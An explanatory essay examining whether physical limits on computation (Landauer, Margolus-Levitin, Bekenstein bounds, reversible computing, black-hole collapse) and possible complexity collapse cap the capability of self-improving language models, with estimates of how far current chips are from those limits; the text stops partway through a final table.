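# Do physical limits and the breakdown of complex systems set a ceiling on the intelligence of language models?

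## The argument for a ceiling and the terms it uses

The ceiling argument is that artificial intelligence cannot keep improving forever. Its defenders usually give two reasons: the laws of physics limit how much computation is possible, and very complex systems may stop working as a whole. They are responding to an older idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Today the dispute is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, a ceiling means a level of capability that a process cannot pass, however much effort goes into it. Capability means how well a system performs across a stated range of tasks. We use it in place of "intelligence", which is much harder to define.

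### What a language model is and what it consumes

A language model is a program that takes a text and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the estimate again. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set by training. During training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

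Developers then train the model in further stages. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), these later stages have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. The parameters normally do not change after training.

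All of this consumes text, chips, electricity and time. Engineers count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Running a finished model also takes computation, because every new token requires another pass through the network. Developers now use a lot of computation at this stage by having models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which is one reason physics matters to the argument.

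Three trends have contributed to this demand for computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to ten. Effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grows by roughly one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) every year. Only the hardware and spending trends bring computation closer to a physical limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same operations.

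### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's reasoning depends on repetition. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the one before. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for anything from humans doing nearly all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops that fizzle out. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively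 Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) uses a stricter definition that requires the system to become better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not.

Good doesn't specify how large each improvement is, and much depends on this. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and that someone then applies to its own code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent. After a few more passes, the program stops improving because it has run out of improvements it can find, without coming anywhere near a physical limit or becoming too complex to function.

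### The premises

Set out step by step, the ceiling argument runs like this:

1. Physics bounds computation. A finite stock of matter, energy and time supports only finitely many operations.
2. Intelligence needs computation.
3. Very complex systems lose coherence, and with it capability.
4. So recursive self-improvement must level off.

Coherence here is the degree to which a system's steps and answers stay consistent and serve one goal. The third premise, complexity collapse, is the conjecture that beyond some level of complexity a system becomes unstable and gets worse.

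The premises in the list give two separate routes to the conclusion. The first two premises are enough by themselves. A machine with N bits of memory can be in at most 2^N different states, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and on any fixed measure of performance at least one of those programs scores as high as any other. Self-improvement cannot take the machine past its best program. This argument does not involve coherence, and it does not show how good the best program is. It also holds only for a fixed stock of resources. A system that kept acquiring matter and energy would keep raising its own bound, though only as fast as it could spread through space.

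The third premise does not depend on physics. If complexity collapse is real, it would affect even a machine with unlimited computation. But a ceiling on capability follows only if more capability always requires more complexity of the harmful kind, an assumption the argument's defenders tend to leave unstated. Engineers sometimes improve a system by making it simpler. If that remains possible, premise 3 limits complexity but does not limit capability.

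The two routes are independent, so refuting one does not refute the other and, less obviously, evidence for one does not support the other. *The Myth of Endless Intelligence* (2026), a blog essay, likens endlessly growing intelligence to perpetual motion and describes both as subject to "the deeper economics of physical and cognitive coherence". Perpetual motion is ruled out by laws that physicists can write down and have tested for well over a century, but nobody has a comparable law of cognitive coherence. The comparison therefore makes the third premise seem as certain as the first, when it is not.

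A post by two master's students, Arifette and Dabert, combines the routes slightly differently. They cite heat, energy supply and the Landauer limit (the minimum heat released by erasing one bit), then add that as AI systems grow more complex, "the difficulty of making meaningful improvements increases", so progress may approach a limit. This differs from premise 3, loss of coherence, which would make the next version worse than the last. A system can be hard to improve and still be coherent, and growing difficulty can slow progress indefinitely without stopping it.

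### Three claims in one

"There is a ceiling" can mean that a ceiling exists, that it is near, or that it will stop progress before anything else does. These three claims need very different evidence.

It is easy to show that a ceiling exists, because a proof or a well-tested physical law is enough. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, the most information that a region of space can hold, and problems that provably no computer can solve. They also concede that such limits give little help in deciding whether a particular feat, such as simulating a whole human brain, is achievable.

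Showing that a ceiling is near requires measuring present systems and the limit in the same units, and knowing how fast the gap between them is closing. Suppose a physical limit lay ten orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, and at that rate the gap would close in about 17 years. If spending stayed constant and only computation per dollar grew, by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take about 57 years. These estimates measure the gap in operations, and converting operations into capability requires further measurements.

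The claim that the ceiling binds first is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing the ceiling with every other factor that could slow progress. Genewein and colleagues name seven, including a shortage of good training data, costs that exceed returns, the growing difficulty of research, the lack of reliable ways to score superhuman work, and a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. A physical ceiling binds first only if it limits capability at a lower level than all of these do. For complexity collapse, telling evidence would be a case in which capability fell as a system grew more complex while data, computation and money were still plentiful. A plateau, meaning an observed flattening of progress, would not settle the matter, because any of the seven factors could produce one.

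Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together. They expect the stopping point to depend on diminishing returns or on hard limits to the growth of effective compute, but do not say where it is.

### The kinds of ceiling

Ceilings differ in what sets them and in whether anything could lift them. Ord distinguishes six kinds:

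- Limits of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and could not forecast every chaotic system.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
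- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may make far worse use of its computation than some other design would.
- Limits of training data. Much knowledge is hard to put into words, or depends on a context that nobody recorded, and a very intelligent system may be unable to acquire the skills that rest on it.
- Earlier limits. The climb may stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

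Physics in the strict sense sets only the resource limit and part of the first limit. The hardware and algorithmic limits hold only within the paradigm, so they are ceilings for one technology and not for AI as such. A correct calculation of the ultimate physical bound could therefore have no bearing on where progress stops. Ord notes that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume it will continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and he warns that it might end significantly lower.

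Complexity collapse is not a separate item in the list. Ord raises it a little later, when he considers what might damp the growth. He suggests that growth could stop before reaching any optimum if the system were "straining under the growing size or complexity". He gives no mechanism or estimate for this, and his mathematics is compatible with it happening or not happening.

### Who has argued for a ceiling

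Yampolskiy argues for a ceiling directly from physics. Software needs hardware and hardware obeys physics, so "there are ultimate physical limits to computation". He adds that more complex systems have more components, which take more matter, so the supply of matter caps the intelligence that anyone could achieve. This is hard to fault as a claim that a limit exists. He also says that we are "obviously far away" from any such limit, so he asserts the first of the three claims and denies the second.

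Yampolskiy expects more trouble from software. Some problems have a best solution that greater intelligence cannot improve. Checkers, which computer scientists have solved completely, is one example. Other problems have no solution, and for some, every practical method will remain approximate if the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold. These observations are sound, but they put ceilings on individual tasks. A machine that plays perfect checkers can still get better at chess or chemistry. Yampolskiy also leaves open whether a system can deliberately invent something more capable, and so more complex, than itself, which he calls the fundamental open problem of the field. That question is close to premise 3, but his doubt is about the designer's ability rather than the stability of what it designs.

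The software engineer Steve Newman argues more tentatively for a limit set by complexity in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post written when GPT-4 was a leading model. He observes that feedback loops always reach some limit eventually, and suggests several candidates for AI: computing hardware, training data, the rising difficulty of finding improvements, and "some sort of complexity limit on intelligence". He draws an analogy with rocketry, where a somewhat larger Earth would have made it nearly impossible to reach orbit. He says only that it is conceivable that raw intelligence likewise gets steeply harder to increase beyond the human level, as the facts to keep in mind multiply and the connections between them grow subtler. Newman has no equation for minds like the one engineers use to relate a rocket's fuel to the speed it must reach.

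A related argument, often cited alongside these, does not depend on a ceiling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons to doubt that growth will be this fast. He says they do not make such growth physically impossible, but they do put the burden of proof on those who predict it.

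Only one of Thorstad's five points concerns physics, and it is more about practical obstacles, such as overheating circuits and transistors about ten atoms across, than ultimate limits. The others are that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance, and that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. With such a bottleneck, if nine-tenths of a job can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad also recalls a well-known 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

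Thorstad bases his argument about ideas partly on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. He notes that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up its pace by using much more labour and capital. In a serious reply, Genewein and colleagues observe that if AI systems could do the research, a little over a year's growth in effective compute would supply eighteen times as many researchers. Thorstad would answer that ideas run out because of the problem, whoever is working on it. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether research productivity falls faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Genewein and colleagues admit that their reply covers only the thinking, since experiments still take time and equipment.

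### Why the measure matters

Intelligence has no agreed unit, which is a problem for the whole subject and for the last of Thorstad's reasons. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computation yielded only linear gains on measures that included Elo ratings at chess and Go. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. So if a program gains 400 points every decade, the same improvement is linear in Elo and exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential increase, and these odds seem to be one, at least for chess and Go. Whether they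 reflect intelligence any better than Elo does is unsettled.

The Elo example shows that the same progress can look steady, accelerating or sluggish depending on the scale, so an apparent plateau may come from the choice of units. A true ceiling would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because if strength cannot pass some finite level, neither can its logarithm.

In other pairs of measures, one reaches its maximum while the other becomes infinite. Ord compares reliability, the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, with the average time it works between failures. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability gains less than one percentage point, but it fails a tenth as often and lasts about ten times as long between failures. At 100 per cent, reliability can rise no further and the time between failures is infinite. He sees something similar in the time horizon, a popular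 measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It gives the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An infinite time horizon would mean flawless work on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

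One formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, is broad enough to escape this kind of objection. Genewein and colleagues use it as a reference point. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Its ceiling is, by definition, the score of an idealised agent called AIXI. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for even linear gains in the score.

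## Physical limits on computation

The claim that physics bounds computation is the best-supported premise of the ceiling argument. Physicists have derived separate bounds on the energy a computer uses, the rate at which it works, the information it holds and the speed at which its parts communicate. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* traces the energy bound to statistical mechanics, the rate bound to quantum mechanics and the communication bound to relativity. A machine that broke one of these bounds would contradict much well-tested physics. But the bounds rule out less than people often suppose, and engineers already know a way around the energy bound.

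### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. For each erased bit, the heat is at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

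Erasing a bit must release heat because, under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall on average. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) explains this with a memory that consists of one particle and two wells. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. It may start in either well, but a reset always leaves it in the left one. This reduces two possibilities to one, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2 and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds entropy Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

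Bérut and colleagues also built this memory, using a laser beam that switched rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart to hold a glass bead in water. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat levelled off at the Landauer value. The bead ended in the correct well at most about 95 per cent of the time. Imperfect erasure can release less heat, and at 95 per cent success the theoretical minimum drops from 0.69kT to 0.49kT.

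Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this complication by using a barrier high enough to stop the particle hopping back. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles, they found that erasing a full bit takes 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, against a predicted 0.69 kT. When they repeated almost the same manipulation without the tilt that forces the particle into one well, so that the cycle destroyed no information, the work fell to 0.05 kT. This control links the work to the loss of information rather than to moving the particle.

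*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an apparent exception, an experiment in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of energy because the two wells that could hold the particle were unequal in width. Resetting the particle into the wider well gives it more room to move, which offsets part of the entropy that the memory loses. Moving the particle back to the narrower well cancels the saving, so the second law still holds.

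Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy it needs overall only if its surroundings are also cold, as in deep space. The limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy for each erasure at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of that at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator that moves heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin needs at least 99 joules of work for every joule it removes, which cancels the saving.

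### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasure, and computation does not have to erase anything. An operation erases information only if its output does not determine its input. The physicist Seth Lloyd (1999), in *Physical limits to computation*, recalls an old and mistaken belief, often credited to John von Neumann, that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

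An AND gate receives two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and there is no way to tell which from the output. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and about 0.8 come out, so each use destroys about 1.2 bits. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so it destroys no information because the input can always be determined from the output.

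The Toffoli gate can compute AND without erasing information. It receives three bits, passes on the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it finishes as the AND of the other two. If it starts as 1, it finishes as their NOT-AND, and engineers can build any digital circuit out of NOT-AND gates. So a computer could in principle run any program, including a language model, on gates that erase no information.

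There is a catch, because every Toffoli gate passes on its inputs along with its result, and a long calculation soon fills the memory with leftovers. Erasing them would bring back the Landauer cost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, published a solution:

1. Run the program forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank memory.

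The machine is left with the input, the answer and a clean workspace. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results. Later versions need much less memory but more steps.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the energy it uses. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent one value and drains it to represent the other, and nearly all the energy used becomes heat. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and later draws the charge back into the supply. Suddenly charging a wire of capacitance C and resistance R to voltage V wastes CV²/2, while raising the voltage steadily over a time t, much longer than RC, wastes about CV² × RC/t. If t is a hundred times RC, the waste is a fiftieth of that from sudden charging. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports an experiment in which moving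 charge through a resistor dissipated much less than kT ln 2, as long as the transfer erased no known information.

The main drawback of reversible computing is speed, because faster operations waste more energy. In the formula that Jun and colleagues fitted to their erasure cycles, a cycle of about 15 seconds uses 2.1kT of energy, three times the limit that very slow cycles approach. For a reversible chip, halving the speed halves both the waste per operation and the number of operations per second, so each device gives off a quarter of the heat. With the same cooling, the owner could then run four times as many devices and get twice as many operations per second in total. This eases the limit on heat but requires more spending on hardware. It suits work that many processors can share, but it would slow down a single long chain of reasoning.

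A computer must still erase some information because, as Jun and colleagues point out, it must eventually reset its memory. Setting a bit of unknown content to 0 takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. This adds up to very little if resets are rare, since blanking a terabyte at the limit takes about 2 × 10^-8 joules. Correcting errors takes energy continuously, because noise flips bits at random and the machine must get rid of the unwanted information. Lloyd puts this at εkT ln 2 joules per second for ε errors per second. At room temperature, a machine that performed 10^20 operations a second with one error in every 10^15 would use only 3 × 10^-16 watts for error correction, so the power required becomes significant only at extreme speeds.

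Engineers had built circuits on these principles by the 1990s, and Lloyd cites considerable reductions in the heat they produced. Progress since then has been slow. The German magazine article *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (t3n, 2026) describes a promising component from the American start-up Vaire Computing but adds that further demonstrators must follow. The component is still far from a processor that could run a language model. No known physics rules out such a processor, however, so the Landauer limit constrains only irreversible computing. Arifette and Dabert list the limit among their reasons to expect AI progress to level off, but they would also need to show that reversible machines will stay impractical.

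### The limit on speed

Reversible machines remain subject to a quantum limit on how fast anything can change. Consider a system with average energy E above the lowest energy it can have. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that it needs at least a time h/4E to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its present one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If each operation requires one such change, then

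operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

where ħ (h-bar) is h divided by 2π.

The proof uses the fact that a quantum state combines components with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its original form only when the components are far enough out of phase. For example, an equal combination of energies 0 and 2E has average energy E. Its higher-energy component completes half an oscillation in time h/(4E), which reverses that component's sign and makes the state fully distinguishable from the original. With less energy, the components take longer to move out of phase.

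One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 changes a second. Margolus and Levitin show that this rate applies to a system flipping between two states, and that a system passing through a long series of different states can change at most half as fast. One kilogram, with all its mass counted as energy (E = mc²), has 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a bound of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. An early version of Lloyd's paper used the lower rate and gave 2.7 × 10^50. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because a thousand processors with a thousandth of the energy each would each run a thousand times slower.

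Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. According to *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009), he put the maximum at mc²/h bits per second, or about 10^47 for each gram of computer. One kilogram gives 1.4 × 10^50, a quarter of the figure from the later theorem. The paper also argues that gravity limits any processor that works strictly one step at a time to about 10^43 bits per second, whatever its mass. This claim is more speculative because it concerns conditions in which quantum effects and gravity both matter, and physicists have no tested theory of those conditions.

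Margolus and Levitin's theorem is secure, but there is a good objection to using it as a speed limit for computers. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical quantum systems in which computing steps can follow one another arbitrarily fast for a given energy. These steps can take less time than the theorem's minimum for reaching a fully distinguishable state, which many later writers had treated as the minimum for any computing step. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, makes the same point. Physics gives good reasons to believe in both extra limits, so Jordan's result does not make unlimited computation possible. It does mean that energy alone does not establish the conventional estimate of 5.4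 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram.

### The limits on memory and distance

A computer of a given size and energy can also hold only so much information. According to a bound that Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, a region of radius R containing energy E holds at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. One kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres can hold at most 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

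Bekenstein derived this result from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world, and the hole must grow enough to compensate. An object that held too much information for its size and energy would enlarge the hole too little, and total entropy would fall. The roles of size and energy also make sense without black holes. Storing more information in the same space requires finer patterns, whose shorter wavelengths take more energy.

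The Bekenstein bound is very loose. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of pure radiation in a one-litre box could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, roughly one hundred-billionth of what the bound allows.

Distance delays communication but doesn't limit the total amount of computation. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. In a processor that ticks three billion times a second, a signal covers at most 10 centimetres per tick. A signal needs at least a microsecond, or 3,000 ticks, to cross a 300-metre data centre, and 42 milliseconds, or more than 120 million ticks, to cross a computer the size of the Earth.

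This delay limits how fast a language model can write, because the model produces one token at a time and the calculation for each token passes through the network's layers in order. If a network had 100 layers and each layer required one exchange across the whole machine, a machine 300 metres wide could write at most 10,000 tokens a second in a single chain of reasoning. An Earth-sized machine would need over four seconds for each token. The larger machine could instead run a huge number of smaller models in parallel, each in a part of the machine small enough to avoid long delays. The speed of light therefore limits how large a single, tightly connected model can usefully become, but has much less effect on the combined output of many models.

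### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined these bounds in an imaginary computer that weighs one kilogram, occupies one litre and uses all its mass as energy for computing. He called it the "ultimate laptop", and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2000. He also worked out what a kilogram could do as ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, and as a black hole:

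| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | about 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| Radiation in one litre (the ultimate laptop) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

In the ultimate laptop, each bit can flip about 10^19 times a second, or billions of times before a signal can cross the machine. The laptop can therefore reach its full rate only on work that divides into many nearly independent parts. Compressing the laptop shortens the signal delay but leaves less room for memory. At the extreme, it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, which by Lloyd's estimate would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Determining whether anyone could program it, even in principle, would require a theory of quantum gravity that does not yet exist.

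No one could build anything like the ultimate laptop. Its energy is equivalent to about 21 megatons of TNT, and while running, its memory would resemble a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Some laboratory quantum computers flip bits as fast as their energy permits, but they use only the tiny energy of the interactions that drive the flips. Designers keep those energies low so they can control the parts precisely, and nobody knows how to control an exploding plasma that precisely.

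Errors also limit the laptop's speed. It has to expel them as heat through its surface, and even radiating at its full temperature it could expel only about 7 × 10^40 bits a second. It could therefore tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Lloyd calculates that expelling bits at that rate would require 4 × 10^26 watts flowing in and out, slightly more than the entire output of the Sun. He takes this as a sign that any real machine must run well below the maximum speed.

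The table's figure for ordinary matter is a more sensible guide to a practical limit, and it is tens of billions of times lower. It still assumes that engineers could control every nucleus in a kilogram of material and move data in and out. Reading 10^23 bits of memory once, over a connection carrying 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

### Roberts's black-hole argument

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts applies physical limits to fears of runaway AI. He argues that in extreme scenarios, AI is imagined to have unlimited computation and to be able to do anything logically possible. Real AI runs on GPUs, the chips that train and operate language models, and GPUs have mass. Roberts estimates that a single cluster would collapse into a black hole if it grew to roughly 10^37 GPUs. GPT-4 was trained on something like 10^4.

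A large enough pile of computers collapses into a black hole because its mass grows faster than its radius. At constant density, the mass of N computers is proportional to N, but the radius of the pile is proportional to the cube root of N. An object becomes a black hole when its radius falls to 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant, m is the object's mass and c is the speed of light. This critical radius grows in proportion to N, so it eventually exceeds the pile's actual radius. Roberts assumes a server that holds eight GPUs, weighs 130 kilograms and fills 0.15 cubic metres. With these figures, the pile becomes a black hole at about 2 × 10^37 GPUs, when it has the mass of 150 million Suns and a radius nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

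The argument is correct, but other problems would arise long before the collapse. Light would take 48 minutes to cross the pile. The solar system contains only slightly more than one Sun's mass of material, and a far smaller pile would crush the electronics at its centre. Spacing the servers ten times further apart would raise the threshold for collapse about thirtyfold, but it would also lengthen the delays. Roberts himself expects financial and engineering limits to stop the growth of clusters much earlier.

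A more general version of the limit does not depend on GPUs. Stephen Hsu, in *Physical limits on information processing*, combines Margolus and Levitin's theorem with the condition that the computer must not become a black hole. He finds that the maximum number of operations per second grows only as the cube root of the computer's volume, so eight times the volume allows only twice the rate. Even so, a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres and the mass of eleven Earths could perform up to about 4 × 10^76 operations a second.

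### From hardware to intelligence

Roberts asks whether any power that people attribute to a godlike AI would be possible with 10^37 GPUs but impossible with 10^36, and he does not name one. He also notes that humans do science without any GPUs, and concludes that physical limits probably do not matter in practice for AI, even as a very transformative technology. He thinks they matter for those who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god. With this sensible conclusion, Roberts gives up most of what someone would need to argue for a nearby ceiling. The black-hole argument establishes that self-improvement must stop somewhere, but that point may lie far above anything people hope for or fear.

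The difficulty goes beyond Roberts's essay. Physical bounds apply to the number of operations and bits, and do not measure what those operations accomplish. Two programs can use the same number of operations on the same machine and differ greatly in capability. Yampolskiy's argument that the supply of matter caps intelligence has this problem, because a better arrangement of the same components needs no extra matter. His conclusion holds only once the best arrangement has been found, and we cannot tell from physics how good that arrangement is.

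*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) explicitly links physical limits to capability. It assumes that gains in capability depend on computation, data and algorithmic efficiency, each raised to some power. It then uses the Landauer limit, along with limits on memory and communication, to cap how fast capability can grow. Such a cap can rule out infinite capability at a finite date, but it could still allow steady growth to continue forever. The part of the cap that depends on the Landauer limit would not apply to reversible computers.

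Their unit of capability causes another problem. It divides a model's error on a set of benchmarks by the lowest possible error, and a lower ratio means higher capability. If the lowest error really is a minimum, the ratio can never go below one, so capability on this scale has a maximum. That maximum comes from the choice of benchmarks and would exist even if computation had no physical limits.

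Physical limits directly restrict capability on tasks that a machine can solve only by trying a vast number of possibilities. A 256-bit secret key, for example, has about 10^77 possible values. If the ultimate laptop had tested one key per operation since the Big Bang, it would have tried about two in every billion. In the same time, a machine ten times as powerful could test the same fraction of possible keys only if the key were no more than about three bits longer. These figures assume that the search tries keys one by one. A quantum search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs only about the square root of the number of keys, or some 3 × 10^38 steps, which is far fewer than the number of operations the laptop could have performed.

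## How far present hardware and energy supply are from the limits

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to measure how close today's machines are to the physical limits on computation, and how far effective compute could grow before reaching one. They leave out regulation and other human constraints. They wrote the paper for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They call it "a rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

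### The Forethought estimate

Davidson and colleagues estimate the room left for each source of growth in effective compute:

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| More efficient chips | about 2 with present technology, about 6 in all |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

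The total room for improvement is 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 33 with the Sun's entire output. Software accounts for more than half of the 24, and no physical law determines the software figure.

The chip figure starts from the Landauer limit, at which one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and returns one, so it loses about 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is lower by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

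By one estimate, AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. The same estimate is that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of 5.5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add about nine more, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts.

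### How many bits an operation erases

Ten erasures per operation is the weakest number in the chip calculation. Ten is little more than the difference between the number of bits that enter the operation and the number that leave it. An ordinary multiplier contains many gates, and most of them destroy information, as an AND gate does. To lose only ten bits overall, the circuit would have to undo its intermediate results instead of discarding them. The figure that Davidson and colleagues give as the limit for non-reversible computing therefore depends on reversible logic inside each multiplier.

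*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. About a tenth of these switch at a time, so an operation takes at least 30 switches, and control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors. For ordinary logic, 1,000 erasures per operation is therefore a more realistic assumption than ten. This lowers the limit from 3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule and shrinks the gap between present hardware and the limit from 6.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

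An ordinary transistor cannot work at the Landauer limit, because it has to store more energy than that to hold its value against thermal noise, and a conventional chip recovers almost none of that energy. Ho and colleagues put the energy per switch at between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, which is ten to several hundred times the limit. With 1,000 switches per floating-point operation, the room for improvement above 10^13 FLOP per joule falls to between 2 and 3.5 orders of magnitude.

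Wires add to the cost. In Ho and colleagues' model, the energy for one operation is

(energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Engineers have made transistors much smaller, but the capacitance of chip wiring was about 2 picofarads per centimetre in both 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage would help, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. But according to the study, a practical circuit running below about 0.1 volts would need so much error correction that the energy saving would probably disappear.

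The study repeatedly draws each quantity at random from a plausible range, and its central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Ideal energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train language models. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. Davidson and colleagues took their figure of two orders of magnitude for present technology from this result.

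| Assumption | Limit, FLOP per joule | Today, FLOP per joule | Gap, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per 8-bit operation | 3 × 10^19 | 10^13 | 6.5 |
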